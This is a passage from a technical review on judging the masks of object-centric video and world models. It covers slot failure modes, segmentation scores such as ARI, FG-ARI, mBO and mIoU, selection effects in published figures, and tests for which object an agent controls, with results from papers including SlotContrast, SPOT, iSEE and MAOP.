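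Seong, Moon and Heo (2026), in *From Vicious to Virtuous Cycles*, describe the attention maps of recent video models as sharp but noisy, with stray patches far from the object, and the decoder masks as coherent but blurred. They attribute the noise to the fine-grained features of the pretrained image encoder. The blur comes partly from training on squared error, because when an edge's position is uncertain, the decoder minimizes its expected error by averaging the possible outputs.

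Moon and Heo (2026), in *Selective Synergistic Learning for Video Object-Centric Learning*, measured how well a model's attention map and decoder mask agree. They used the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which is 100 when two groupings are identical and around 0 when they agree only by chance. SlotContrast, an existing video model, scored 73.0. Their method raised the score to 85.7 by training the decoder mask to match the attention map near object edges, and the attention map to match the decoder mask inside objects.

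*Learning Object-Centric Representations Based on Slots in Real World Scenarios* (2025) also adds a loss that pulls the two masks together, on the grounds that both should ideally encode the same relationship between objects and pixels. This may improve both masks, but their agreement is then no longer independent evidence that either is right. Moon and Heo found that the alignment method in Seong and colleagues' earlier paper spread noise and blur between the two maps.

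If the attention mask and the decoder mask disagree, the decoder mask is usually better evidence of what a slot contains. When a decoder draws each slot separately, as in the original Slot Attention design, it can get the player's outline only from the player's slot. A decoder mask that fits the player therefore shows that the slot contains the player's position and shape. An attention mask with the same outline doesn't show this, and neither kind of mask rules out leakage.

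### What visible failures mean

One common failure is an object split between slots. When each slot could propose only one likely colour per pixel, Stocking and colleagues found cars with separate masks for the body and windscreen. They suspect that pixels near the edge of the glass could plausibly have either of two colours, and the model could represent both only by assigning them to different slots. Allowing three likely colours per slot produced masks that better matched how objects moved. The split probably started with an assumption about colour, but it still leaves no single slot describing the whole car, so a predictor has to learn that the two pieces move together.

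Slots can also share an object by overlapping. Chatzisavvas, Rigas and colleagues (2026), in *When Slots Compete*, measure the overlap between two slots' attention maps $p$ and $q$, summing over image locations $n$:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(p,q)=\frac{\sum_n p_n q_n}{\sum_n \left(p_n+q_n-p_n q_n\right)}$$

If both slots have a weight of 0.5 everywhere on a car and 0 elsewhere, their overlap is 0.25/0.75, or 0.33. If one slot covers the whole body and the other the whole windscreen, the overlap is 0, so this measure doesn't detect that the car is split cleanly between them. A picture that colours each pixel by its strongest mask shows that split in two colours, but if the slots have weights of 0.51 and 0.49 all over the car, it shows one perfect mask.

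Chatzisavvas and colleagues merge slots that overlap heavily by taking a weighted average of their vectors. Merging slots in an already trained model raised its average best overlap with labelled objects in photographs from 44.0 to 46.0 per cent, although the baseline varied by about as much between runs. Merging during training raised it to 47.8 per cent. These gains suggest that at least some of the overlapping slots described the same object.

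The opposite failure is putting two objects in one mask. SlotMIM, an image model, assigns every patch to one of 512 prototypes shared across all images. *Mask-supervised Object-centric Representation Learning with LeJEPA* (2026) shows examples in which SlotMIM fails to separate objects of the same category. This can be harmless if the aim is to recognise categories, and OODP groups all its walls together by design. But if two monsters move independently, a model must describe them separately to predict both.

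Merging can also result from spare slots. In video, slots with no object to represent can become nearly identical. Slot Attention applies the same computation to every slot, so these slots keep receiving nearly the same information. Zhang and colleagues point out that if several new objects then appear, the spare slots may all represent the same object.

Grouping by colour is more damaging. Papa and colleagues gave the objects in two synthetic datasets complex textures and found that each of MONet's slots collected fragments of one colour from several objects, which they call hyper-segmentation. MONet reconstructed the images more accurately than the baseline version of Slot Attention, so reconstruction error did not reveal the problem. But a small network that predicted each object's properties from the slots did worse with MONet's, which shows that the failure affected the representation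 as well as the pictures.

Masks that divide the image into stripes are also a bad sign. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Shepherding Slots to Objects*, often saw Slot Attention divide images from PTR, a synthetic visual-reasoning dataset, into stripes unrelated to the objects. They suspect that the model relied on the part of each feature that encodes its location, because patterns related to objects were harder to learn. Zhang and colleagues saw similar divisions in some runs despite low reconstruction error. A slot in such a model represents a region of the screen, so a player walking across the level would pass from one slot to the next.

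A background spread over all the slots may be harmless. If the background is plain grey, any slot can draw it without storing much. The strongest-mask rule also exaggerates the problem, since tiny differences between seven slots that each have a weight of about one seventh will produce a colourful patchwork. Kim and colleagues call this spread "bleeding" and take it more seriously, because it makes it hard to predict whether a slot will contain an object alone or an object mixed with background.

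Masks that bleed into the background need not mix objects with each other. On CLEVR6, a dataset of simple shapes on a plain background, ten runs of Slot Attention had an average ARI of 63.0 with the background included. FG-ARI, which counts only the pixels of labelled foreground objects, averaged 97.1. The objects were nearly always separate from one another, even in runs where the background was divided badly. Bleeding would matter more on a textured or moving background, because a slot that draws part of the background also has to store what that part looks like.

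Finally, slots can exchange objects over time. Zhang and colleagues compared the first frame of synthetic videos with the 16th or the 128th. With ordinary Slot Attention, FG-ARI within frames averaged 78.1 for the short gap and 69.6 for the long one, but the same slot captured the same object only 26.3 and 12.8 per cent of the time. MESH raised those percentages to 80.2 and 55.4. A swap doesn't affect the separation within a frame, because the order of the slots is arbitrary, but it matters for a predictor that treats slot 2 as the monster in every frame. Readers can't detect swaps from a figure made of unrelated single frames.

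### When a missing mask is informative

The design of Stocking and colleagues' driving model gives some support to their view that a vehicle without a mask has no separate representation. The model's decoder draws each slot separately, and training encourages the model to keep everything needed to colour a pixel in one slot. If a van appears in the reconstructed frame, at least one slot must contain information about it. If every slot that helps to draw the van also draws the road around it, the van's information shares a slot with the road's.

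The argument depends on the van appearing in the reconstruction. If it doesn't, the model may have lost the van, or it may have kept information about it that the decoder didn't draw. The second is possible because the network that forecasts the car's path reads each slot's full vector, while the decoder works from a 32-number summary of it. Information about the van could therefore improve the forecast without appearing in any mask.

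Even when the van appears, the type of picture matters. If the van's slot has a weight of 0.38 across the van and the road's slot has 0.42, the van will look like part of the road in a picture that shows only the strongest mask at each pixel. A van split between one slot for its body and another for its windscreen also has no single mask, but those two slots might contain nothing about any other vehicle.

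Attention masks are less reliable evidence of which objects have slots. A DeepObjectLog slot can represent a whole card while attending to a small part of it, so the lack of a card-shaped attention mask is weak evidence that the card has no slot.

### Selection effects

Kim and colleagues begin their paper with two training runs of Slot Attention that differ only in their random seed, which determines the model's starting point. The masks separate the objects from the background in one run but not in the other. Readers shown only one of these runs could have concluded either that the method works or that it fails, depending on which run they saw.

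Like the pictures, the scores varied widely. Across the ten runs on CLEVR6, the ARI had a mean of 63.0 and a standard deviation of 42.1. Six runs at 95 and four at 15 would give similar figures, so there may be no run that scored near the mean. GOLeWM's slots also vary between runs.

Showing only the best run hides how much the masks vary between runs. If a method produces clean masks in only one run out of five, a researcher who trains it ten times still has an 89 per cent chance of getting at least one clean run, since $1-0.8^{10}\approx 0.89$. Researchers have even more frames to choose from, because one video can contain thousands.

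Authors also choose which masks to display, as Zhu and colleagues did for MAOP. For SlotMIM, *Mask-supervised Object-centric Representation Learning with LeJEPA* displays the soft maps of the five prototypes, out of 512, that are assigned the most patches. This favours large regions, so a small object with a prototype of its own could be missing. Selection could therefore also make a model look worse than it is, which matters here because the paper is criticising SlotMIM. To guard against this, the paper shows a partition that covers every patch next to the soft maps.

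Labels can also be used to choose which masks a figure shows. For their tracking figure, Stocking and colleagues used an algorithm to find the predicted mask that best fits each labelled object. The figure therefore shows that some mask follows the car, but not how many other masks follow no particular object. Their pictures also come from a version of the model trained for up to 600,000 steps, while their scores come from a version trained for 200,000. This difference probably matters little, because they report that segmentation improved only slightly in between.

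### An inspection procedure

Most of these problems are avoidable if inspectors decide in advance what to look at and how to judge it.

1. Write down the criteria before looking at any masks. For the game, one criterion might be that a single slot has at least 80 per cent of the total weight on the player's pixels in 95 per cent of frames. Decide how to treat ambiguous cases as well, because, as Papa and colleagues note, heavily overlapping shapes can have more than one reasonable segmentation. Counting slots isn't enough. *Neurosymbolic Object-Centric Learning with Distant Supervision* treats a slot as active if more than 1 per cent of its pixels have a weight above 0.1, then compares the number of active slots with the number of objects. If a model split one object and merged two others, the count would still be right.

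2. Draw frames at random from videos that the model didn't train on, as Kim and colleagues did with images for their visual comparison. Take them from different videos, since neighbouring frames are almost copies of each other. If 100 independent frames contain no failures, the true failure rate is probably below 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Five perfect frames are compatible with a failure rate of 45 per cent.

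3. Show every channel, including empty ones and duplicates. State whether the masks come from a detector, from attention or from a decoder, and report their original resolution and any averaging over heads.

4. Keep the raw weights and use the same colour scale for every panel. A useful extra panel shows the gap between the largest and second-largest weight at each pixel. For the pixel between the monster and the wall, the gap is 0.04, so it would appear almost black even though the strongest-mask picture gives it a solid colour.

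5. Repeat the inspection on several training runs and report all of them, including the failures. Use the same saved version of each model for the pictures and the scores.

6. Follow objects through occlusions and close encounters. Check which slot holds the monster before the player walks in front of it, while it is hidden and after it reappears. Then do the same for two identical monsters that cross paths. Colour and appearance can't tell these two apart, so a model that keeps them in the same slots throughout must be using their positions or motion.

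## How well masks match labelled objects

People can disagree about whether a mask fits an object, so researchers often compare masks with labels that mark each object's pixels. These labels come from human annotators or from the software that rendered the scene. The model isn't trained on them. Researchers usually apply the strongest-mask rule before scoring, so the scores don't reflect how close the weights were.

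### Counting pairs of pixels

The order of the slots is arbitrary, so the score can't depend on which slot holds which object. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) instead compares pairs of pixels. Two pixels should share a mask if they belong to the same labelled object, and have different masks otherwise. Random masks would get some pairs right, so the index subtracts the agreement expected by chance.

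A group of $n$ pixels contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. Let $S_{\text{all}}$ be the number of pairs among all the pixels being scored. Of these pairs, $S_{\text{label}}$ have both pixels in the same labelled object, $S_{\text{mask}}$ have both in the same mask, and $S_{\text{both}}$ meet both conditions. Then

$$\mathrm{ARI}=\frac{S_{\text{both}}-E}{(S_{\text{label}}+S_{\text{mask}})/2-E},\qquad E=\frac{S_{\text{label}}\,S_{\text{mask}}}{S_{\text{all}}}$$

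where $E$ is the number of pairs that would fall together in both the labels and the masks by chance. *Time-Conditioned Generative Modeling of Object-Centric Representations for Video Decomposition and Prediction* (2023) uses this formula in two ways, once with every pixel and once with only the pixels that belong to objects. The version without background is FG-ARI.

FG-ARI ignores background pixels, so masks much larger than their objects can still get a perfect score. For example, an 80 by 80 pixel frame might contain two objects of 100 pixels each. The model gives each object a 400-pixel mask that contains the whole object and no part of the other, and a third mask covers the rest of the frame. The masks group the 200 object pixels perfectly, so $S_{\text{label}}$, $S_{\text{mask}}$ and $S_{\text{both}}$ all equal 9,900 and the score is 1, even though the two object masks also include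 600 background pixels.

### Measuring overlap

Intersection over union, or IoU, does penalise the extra pixels. It divides the area that an object and a mask share by the area that they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(G,P)=\frac{|G\cap P|}{|G\cup P|}$$

In the example this is 100/400, or 0.25, for both objects.

Scoring a whole frame with IoU requires deciding which mask to compare with each object. mBO uses the mask with the highest IoU for each labelled object and averages those values, so two objects may be matched to the same mask. Mean IoU, or mIoU, is usually stricter and matches each object to a different mask.

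The table shows all four scores for the same two objects. The outlines are exact in every case except the first. Background masks don't count towards mBO or mIoU here.

| Masks | ARI | FG-ARI | mBO | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each object whole, in a mask of 400 pixels | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| One object split into two halves | 0.999 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Both objects in one mask | 0.996 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
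| Background split into two halves | 0.11 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Splitting an object in half separates 2,500 pairs of pixels that belong together, which lowers FG-ARI to 0.75. The best mask for that object covers only half of it, so its IoU is 0.5, and the mean IoU of the two objects is also 0.75. The full ARI hardly changes, because the background contains 19.2 million pairs and each object only 4,950.

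*The Background Also Matters* (2023) recommends the full ARI because FG-ARI ignores how well a model segments the background. But a model can raise the full score at the expense of the objects. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-State Slot Attention*, trained a version of their video model without one of its loss terms. Its ARI was 74.4, compared with 68.6 for the complete model, while its FG-ARI was 43.9 instead of 67.6. (Papers usually multiply these scores by 100.)

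### Ways to get a good score with bad masks

When a frame has only one labelled object, FG-ARI is either 0 or 1. If the whole object is in one mask, the formula gives 0/0, which software conventionally counts as 1. If even one pixel of the object falls in another mask, the score is 0. A model that put the entire frame in one mask would therefore score 1 on every such frame.

*SPOT* (2023) tested this on PASCAL, a set of everyday photographs. One mask covering the whole image had an FG-ARI of 49.9, about twice that of the best real model in the comparison. A score like this would be expected if about half the images had a single labelled object. The same mask had an mBO of only 19.1, against 44 or more for the better models. *SPOT* also compared two decoders for its own model. The decoder with the higher FG-ARI, 42.5 against 37.8, did worse on mBO and mIoU, and in the example pictures its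 masks split a bear, a horse and a dog into pieces.

Tran and colleagues simulated the same failure and report an FG-ARI of 1.000 and an mBO of 0.147 for a single mask. They also report a full ARI of 0.857, but the formula gives 0 for a single mask whenever the labels contain more than one group, so their software apparently handles this case differently. They recommend reporting all four scores and giving more weight to mBO and mIoU.

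But mBO also misses some errors, because it counts only the mask that best matches each object and ignores the rest. In *Divided Attention*, Lao, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested a model on 300 images with two to four independently moving regions. One version reached an average best overlap of 82.9 per cent but found the right number of regions in only 133 images. Another had almost the same overlap, 82.3 per cent, but found the right number in 182.

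*xMOD* (2025) also notes that both forms of ARI favour models that segment large objects well. An object of 1,000 pixels contains about a hundred times as many pairs of pixels as one of 100, so missing a distant pedestrian barely lowers the score. mBO gives every object the same weight. *xMOD* also reports F1@50, which counts a mask as correct only if its IoU with an object is at least 0.5, and penalises both missed objects and surplus masks. On KITTI, a set of videos filmed from a moving car, its best model had a full ARI of 75.8 and an F1@50 of 27.4.

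### Scoring a whole video

Researchers detect objects that swap slots over time by treating all the frames of a video as one large image, in which each slot has one mask and each object has one label. *Temporally Consistent Object-Centric Learning by Contrasting Slots* (2024), which introduced SlotContrast, distinguishes these video scores from "image" scores computed frame by frame. Video scores are now common, and *Semantic Slots for Video Object-Centric Learning* (2026) uses the video versions of all four scores.

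Suppose the two objects of 100 pixels appear in ten frames. Their masks are exact in every frame, but the objects swap slots after the fifth. If each frame is scored separately, FG-ARI and mBO are both 1. Over the whole video, FG-ARI falls to 0 and mBO to 0.33, because each slot covers each object for half the frames. If the swap comes just before the last frame instead, FG-ARI is 0.64 and mBO is 0.82 over the whole video. The penalty therefore depends on how long the wrong assignment lasts.

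Papers also use these metric names differently. Tran and colleagues say their mBO doesn't require an object to stay in the same slot, so it would not detect objects swapping slots. In *SAVi++* (2022), each slot starts from a labelled box around an object in the first frame, and mIoU measures how well that slot covers the same object in later frames. FG-ARI in the same paper penalises changes over time but doesn't depend on which object each slot started from.

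### Why success on simple scenes didn't carry over

Early object-centric models did very well on simple images such as those in CLEVR6. The objects in such datasets often have a single colour, so a model that groups pixels by colour will produce object masks without having learned anything else about objects.

Papa and colleagues tested this with textured objects. They kept the shapes, labels and simple backgrounds the same, so any drop in scores had to come from the textures. MONet grouped the textured objects by colour, and its masks still followed colour after the researchers adjusted its settings and its reconstructions became blurred. Slot Attention did better, and a larger encoder and decoder improved both its ARI and its reconstructions. Texture can therefore be overcome, but good scores on plain shapes had not shown which models could handle it.

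More realistic scenes were harder still. MOVi-C consists of rendered videos in which scanned household objects fall in front of photographic backgrounds. *SPOT* reports an FG-ARI of 43.8 for Slot Attention on MOVi-C images, while dividing every image into the same 11 blocks scores 42.7. On COCO, another collection of everyday photographs, Slot Attention scored 21.4 and seven fixed blocks scored 22.7.

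Pretrained features changed this. DINOSAUR, by Seitzer, Horn and colleagues, takes its features from a network pretrained on a large collection of unlabelled images, and its decoder reconstructs those features rather than the pixels, which removes much of the incentive to group by colour. According to *Learning Object-Centric Representations Based on Slots in Real World Scenarios*, features from DINOv2, a later network of this kind, already correspond well to object boundaries. Tran and colleagues keep that network frozen because training it further on reconstruction would pull its features back towards low-level pixel statistics.

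| mBO, from *SPOT* | MOVi-C | PASCAL | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed blocks (11, 6 and 7) | 19.5 | 24.7 | 16.8 |
| Slot Attention | 26.2 | 24.6 | 17.2 |
| DINOSAUR | 42.4 | 44.0 | 32.3 |
| *SPOT* | 47.3 | 48.3 | 35.0 |

By this measure, Slot Attention's masks on photographs were no better than fixed blocks, but DINOSAUR's were clearly better. Later gains have been smaller. *Unsupervised Structural Scene Decomposition via Foreground-Aware Slot Attention with Pseudo-Mask Guidance* (December 2025) reports an FG-ARI on COCO of 38.7 for its own method and 34.3 for DINOSAUR, but warns that FG-ARI can be unreliable.

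If a frozen pretrained network already gives similar features to all parts of a car, the slots may only have to group those features. A good mask is then still evidence that the model separates the car from the road, but much weaker evidence that it learned to do so by predicting video.

### Results on rendered and real video

Paudel, Chhatkuli and colleagues published some of the most recent video scores in *iSEE* (October 2026). Their model, also called iSEE, builds on SlotContrast and aims to track objects while they are hidden. Each slot has 60 numbers for an object's appearance and four for its position. When the slot's attention drops well below its earlier level, the model treats the object as hidden and keeps its appearance numbers fixed. A separate module estimates where the object has gone.

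iSEE was compared with SlotContrast on MOVi-C, LA-CATER and KITTI. LA-CATER contains rendered scenes of simple geometric objects that pass behind one another or disappear under cones. It has a static-camera version and a moving-camera version. All scores cover whole clips.

| Dataset | SlotContrast FG-ARI | iSEE FG-ARI | SlotContrast mBO | iSEE mBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOVi-C (rendered) | 66.9 | 71.6 | 32.0 | 36.0 |
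| LA-CATER, static camera (rendered) | 94.2 | 96.6 | 21.5 | 23.9 |
| LA-CATER, moving camera (rendered) | 83.1 | 89.4 | 13.7 | 17.8 |
| KITTI (real) | 42.4 | 48.9 | 12.4 | 22.9 |

iSEE leads on every dataset, most clearly in mBO on KITTI. The lead of 4.7 points in FG-ARI on MOVi-C is less certain, because Paudel and colleagues give one value per model. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *TSA*, trained SlotContrast on MOVi-C three times with smaller images, and its FG-ARI averaged 59.9 with a standard deviation of 5.3.

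The LA-CATER results resemble the example of the two objects in oversized masks, with a nearly perfect FG-ARI but an mBO below 25. The mBO is low partly because the model works on a grid of 37 by 37 patches. If an object the size of one patch sits where four patches meet, the best possible mask covers all four, with an IoU of 0.25. Paudel and colleagues found that, with the static camera, a box based on an object's mask had an IoU above 0.5 with the true box in only 29.7 per cent of cases, even just before the object disappeared. A low mBO on small objects can therefore reflect coarse masks more than masks that mix up objects.

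A model can also get a high video score even if its slots often lose track of objects. In LA-CATER's static scenes, SlotContrast had an FG-ARI of 94.2, yet a hidden object returned to its old slot after only 32.2 per cent of the occlusions that Paudel and colleagues scored. Adding iSEE's method for detecting hidden objects raised this to 77.6 per cent but increased FG-ARI by only 0.3 points. Most objects are visible in most frames, so a slot that loses one object after an occlusion barely affects the total. To find out whether slots keep their objects, researchers have to count these returns directly.

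### What the gap between rendered and real video implies

iSEE's FG-ARI is 71.6 on MOVi-C and 48.9 on KITTI. The obvious explanation is that real video is harder, but the datasets differ in other ways. The KITTI encoders trained on just 70 clips, while LA-CATER has about 9,300 training clips for each camera. The KITTI camera also moves with the car. In LA-CATER, where both versions are rendered, the version with a moving camera has an FG-ARI 11.1 points lower for SlotContrast and 7.2 points lower for iSEE. Camera motion could therefore account for some of the gap on KITTI.

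In Nguyen and colleagues' results, real video doesn't always produce lower scores than synthetic video. Their model, TSA, lets a slot stop updating while its object is out of sight. TSA's FG-ARI was 75.1 on MOVi-C and 76.3 on YouTube-VIS HQ, a set of real videos that they class as simple, but 61.2 on OVIS, where real objects often hide one another in long, crowded scenes. SlotContrast's FG-ARI was 59.9, 49.4 and 24.3 on the same three datasets, but its mBO was higher on YouTube-VIS HQ (33.0) than on MOVi-C (27.7).

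The size of the gap depends on the model, the score and the kind of scene, and sometimes there is no gap. A high score on rendered video is poor evidence that a model's masks will be accurate on a busy street. The KITTI scores are more relevant, and they imply that current self-supervised models still often merge or split road users, or lose them from one frame to the next. A researcher who wants to draw conclusions from masks of street scenes needs labels for at least a sample of similar footage.

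### Whose objects the labels describe

Every score is calculated as if the labels were correct, but labels reflect someone's decision about what counts as an object. *SPOT* scored the same masks against labels for individual objects and against labels that group all objects of a class. On COCO, the masks' mBO was 35.0 against the individual-object labels and 44.7 against the class labels.

The effect can be much larger for a world model, which may group things differently for good reason. If an annotator labelled ten equal stretches of wall separately, OODP's single mask for walls would have an IoU of 0.1 with each. If the only two labelled objects always move together and share a mask, FG-ARI would be 0.

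Lao and colleagues avoid some of this by defining an object as a region whose motion cannot be predicted from its surroundings. By that definition, a parked car isn't a separate object in a video from a fixed camera, although most annotators would label it. A model trained to find independently moving regions would score lower for leaving the car in the background, even if it worked as intended. One should check whether the masks follow some other sensible grouping before treating a low score as a failure of separation.

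### Good scores and the contents of slots

A perfect score on a large set of new videos would show that the model divides pixels the same way the labels do. It would not rule out leakage between slots, because all four scores depend only on the masks and the labels. Higher scores also may not go with more useful representations, and *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery* (2026) proposes testing usefulness alongside localisation.

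Paudel and colleagues report a case in which choosing between two versions of iSEE by mBO would have favoured the one with the worse record of where its objects were. One of iSEE's losses encourages a slot to stay similar from frame to frame and to differ from other slots. Normally it applies only to the 60 numbers that store appearance. When they applied it to the whole slot in LA-CATER's static scenes, mBO rose from 23.9 to 28.5 and FG-ARI fell slightly, from 96.6 to 94.7. They then trained a small network to read an object's position from the four numbers meant to store it, and the share of the variation in position that it could explain dropped from 0.94 to 0.69. Some of the missing information may have moved to the other 60 numbers, which this comparison didn't test.

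## Tests of whether a masked object is controllable, moving by itself or static

Overlap scores and pictures of masks can't show which object the agent controls, because control is a relation between an action and the motion that follows. Evidence that MAOP tells objects apart by their behaviour has to come from Zhu and colleagues' separate test for the controllable object, rather than from their mask figures.

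### Comparing an object's motion under every action

Like OODP, MAOP predicts a total effect, or motion, for each moving object under every available action, including those the agent didn't take. Zhu and colleagues calculate how much an object's effect varies across the actions, add up these variances over all frames, and label the object with the largest total as the controllable one:

$$i^{*}=\arg\max_i \sum_t \operatorname{Var}_{a}\big(E_i^t(a)\big)$$

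Here $E_i^t(a)$ is the total effect on object $i$ at time $t$ under action $a$.

Suppose the actions are left, right and no-op (pressing nothing), and the model predicts that the player will move by −2, +2 and 0 pixels. The mean is 0 and the variance is (4 + 4 + 0)/3, or 2.67. A monster walking steadily to the right has a predicted motion of +1 under all three actions, so its variance is 0. The player has the higher variance even if it is standing still, because only its predicted motion depends on the action.

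A single frame can be misleading because walls can block the player's movement. If there is a wall directly to the player's right, the predicted effects are −2, 0 and 0, and the variance drops to 0.89. If there are walls on both sides, the variance drops to 0. Adding up the results from many frames makes it more likely that some of them include a response from the player.

In levels that were new to the model, the test identified the right object 100 per cent of the time in *Monster Kong* and *Flappy Bird*, and 98.75 per cent of the time in *Freeway*. *Freeway* has many moving cars and one chicken, so guessing would usually fail. These results are much better evidence that MAOP represents the player as controllable than the pictures are, because the test uses the motion the model predicts for each masked object.

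The accuracy is weaker evidence about the other objects, because the rule always picks exactly one object as controllable, even in a scene where the agent controls nothing. If the player's variance were 2.67 and the monster's 2.5, the choice would be correct even though the model treated both as controllable. Zhu and colleagues report how often the choice was right but not the variances, which would show how much the monster's motion depended on the action.

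A slot-based world model predicts a vector for each object, not a motion, so leakage between slots can distort the test. If the monster's slot also stores the player's position, changing the action will change that slot even if the monster's predicted path stays the same. An inspector should therefore read each object's position out of its predicted slot and calculate the variance from those positions. If a slot changes with the action but its object's position doesn't, the slot may contain leaked information.

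### Predicting the action from a slot

One can also work backwards from the slots to the action, as *Object-Centric Latent Action Learning* (Klepach, Nikulin and colleagues, 2025) does. The paper aims to let agents learn from videos that have no record of the actions taken. An existing method, LAPO, compresses the change between two frames into a code and trains a second network to predict the later frame from the earlier frame and the code. The code comes to represent the agent's action when only the agent moves, but it also describes the background if the background moves too. To prevent this, Klepach and colleagues split the video into slots and keep only those that matter for control.

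To find those slots, Klepach and colleagues use a small set of videos with known actions. They compress each slot's vectors with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the vectors vary most, and fit a linear regression that predicts the action from the result. This regression is a probe, meaning a small model trained to predict a known fact from a frozen representation. They fit it on four fifths of the data, measure the squared error on the remaining fifth, and repeat this until each fifth has been the test set. They then choose the slot with the lowest average error. The procedure also requires each slot to hold the same thing in every video, so they start the slots from fixed learned vectors instead of random ones.

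The probe's choices agreed with choices made by looking at the masks. On a task in which a robot arm handles a basketball, agents using slots with lower probe errors also imitated the expert more successfully. With eight slots or fewer, one slot held nearly all the useful information. With 11 or 15 slots, two of them shared this information, and combining them worked better than using either alone.

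Klepach and colleagues report that their method recovered about half of the performance that LAPO lost to distracting backgrounds. In four simulated movement tasks, LAPO's average score was 0.13 with moving backgrounds and 0.35 without them, where 1 is the score of an agent trained on all the true actions. Using slots raised the score with moving backgrounds to 0.24, a recovery of (0.24 − 0.13)/(0.35 − 0.13), or 50 per cent. Average recovery was also 50 per cent in four robot-arm tasks. Recovery on individual tasks ranged from 27 to 174 per cent, with the highest figure coming from a walking humanoid whose score rose from only 0.02 to 0.09.

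A later comparison casts some doubt on the size of the benefit. In *Segment to Focus*, Fechner, Adnan and colleagues (2026) reran the slot method on their own data. On the same four movement tasks, with moving backgrounds and changes of colour and camera position, it scored 0.045 and plain LAPO scored 0.076. Klepach and colleagues had reported 0.22 and 0.08 with the same three distractions. The LAPO scores are nearly the same in both papers, so the disagreement is mostly about the slots. But on robot-arm tasks, Fechner and colleagues also found that slots helped, with a success rate of 0.83 against 0.64.

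Even where the probe works, it doesn't single out the object being controlled. Klepach and colleagues' videos show experts, and for the expert who always jumps when fire approaches, a slot containing only the fire would predict the jump. This fits Klepach and colleagues' aim, since they count the hammer and the ball as relevant to control along with the robot arm. But a low probe error means that the slot helps predict what the expert will do, and the slot's object may be a tool, a target or a threat.

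The masks from the robot-arm tasks show a related problem, because the model put the arm and the objects it handled in one slot even when it had slots to spare. Klepach and colleagues had expected separate slots. They blame the lack of variety in the videos, in which the arm and its object usually moved together. The winning slot therefore contained both the controllable arm and the object it was pushing, and the probe score couldn't be used to tell them apart.

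### Models with a separate branch for controlled motion

Some models build the distinction into their architecture by giving the action to only one part of the network. Zhong, Schwing and Peng (2020), in *Disentangling Controllable Object through Video Prediction Improves Visual Reinforcement Learning*, trained such a model on Atari games. One branch predicts its share of the next frame, $I^c$, from earlier frames and the action. Another predicts $I^u$ from the earlier frames alone. A third network looks at the actual frame $o$ and produces a mask $m$ that divides it between them. The main training loss is

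$$\lVert m\odot o-I^c\rVert^2+\lVert(1-m)\odot o-I^u\rVert^2$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. A further term penalises any difference between the whole frame and the sum of the two predictions.

If the mask assigned the player to the branch that doesn't receive the action, that branch would often mispredict which way the player moves, so training shifts the player to the other branch. Nothing equivalent keeps a monster out of the action branch, which also receives the earlier frames and can predict the monster equally well. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the division is "still quite arbitrary". They add a penalty on the mask's total weight, which discourages unnecessary content, and two further losses that tie the mask's movement to the action.

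They checked the masks by eye in three games, and the masks picked out the submarine in *Seaquest*, the paddle in *Breakout* and Pac-Man in *Ms. Pac-Man*. They also gave the masked images to a game-playing agent as extra input. Its average score over 20 games rose from 222.8 to 252.3 per cent, on a scale where a human scores 100. The improvement came from games with an obvious player character, while scores in the others stayed about the same. We would expect this if the masks had found the character, but it doesn't show how often they did.

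Pan, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Iso-Dream*, use three branches. The first receives the actions, the second predicts motion without them, and the third extracts a fixed background from the opening frames. Two masks, $M^s$ and $M^z$, blend their pictures:

$$\hat o=M^s\odot\hat o^s+M^z\odot\hat o^z+(1-M^s-M^z)\odot\hat o^b$$

An extra network infers the action from two successive states of the first branch. This task, called inverse dynamics, forces that branch to encode whatever the action changes. Performance in a driving simulator fell when Pan and colleagues removed this network.

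Without further measures, the first branch could draw the whole frame and leave the second unused. To prevent this, Pan and colleagues make the first branch draw its part of each training frame from a prediction made before seeing that frame, while the second branch can use the frame itself. A training reconstruction is therefore weak evidence of whether the second branch can predict anything. Pan and colleagues' images of predicted future frames are more informative. In one set, the model receives five frames and then predicts 45 more from the actions alone. If a figure's limbs stay in the right place in the first branch's picture, the model must have used the actions, unless it could have inferred the limbs' positions from the earlier frames.

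For another test, Pan and colleagues added bouncing balls to videos of a robot arm. The arm's commands don't affect the balls, so a reader knows in advance which branch should draw them. In the pictures, the arm and the balls mostly appear in the right branches, though Pan and colleagues describe the masks as coarse. They also treat the model's higher image quality as a sign of better separation, but this is less convincing because image quality can improve for other reasons.

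Pictures like these can show which branch draws an object, but not whether the object's motion depends on the action, because the action branch can also draw objects that the action doesn't affect. A monster's appearance in the action-free branch doesn't prove that the monster is uncontrollable either. That branch never receives the action, so it would predict the same path for the monster even if the real monster responded to every button.

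### Subtracting what all actions share

A model doesn't need separate branches for its response to actions to be visible. Li, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *Dueling World Models*, predict the next state under several actions, take the average, and subtract it from each prediction. If $\Delta(z,a)$ is the predicted change from state $z$ under action $a$, the remainder is

$$u(z,a)=\Delta(z,a)-\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{a'}\Delta(z,a')$$

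where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions. For a prediction that lists the player's motion and then the monster's, left gives (−2, +1), right gives (+2, +1) and no-op gives (0, +1). The average is (0, +1), and subtracting it leaves (−2, 0), (+2, 0) and (0, 0), so the monster has disappeared.

Any part of the prediction that is the same for every action appears once in $\Delta(z,a)$ and once in the average, so subtracting the average removes it. This holds whether or not the model is trained, and even when the average covers only a random sample of actions. The average squared size of what remains is the variance in MAOP's test, but MAOP reduces the result to one score per object, while Li and colleagues keep the whole vector.

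On *Freeway*, Li and colleagues used probes to check what this vector contained. It explained 80 to 88 per cent of the variation in the chicken's movement, depending on how many frames the game skipped between decisions. It explained essentially none of the variation in the traffic, although the model's full state contained plenty of information about the cars. The method also worked on two existing models, which they left unchanged. In six combinations of model and task, the raw predicted change explained at most 5 per cent of the variation in physical motion, while the vector left after subtraction explained 19 to 52 per cent.

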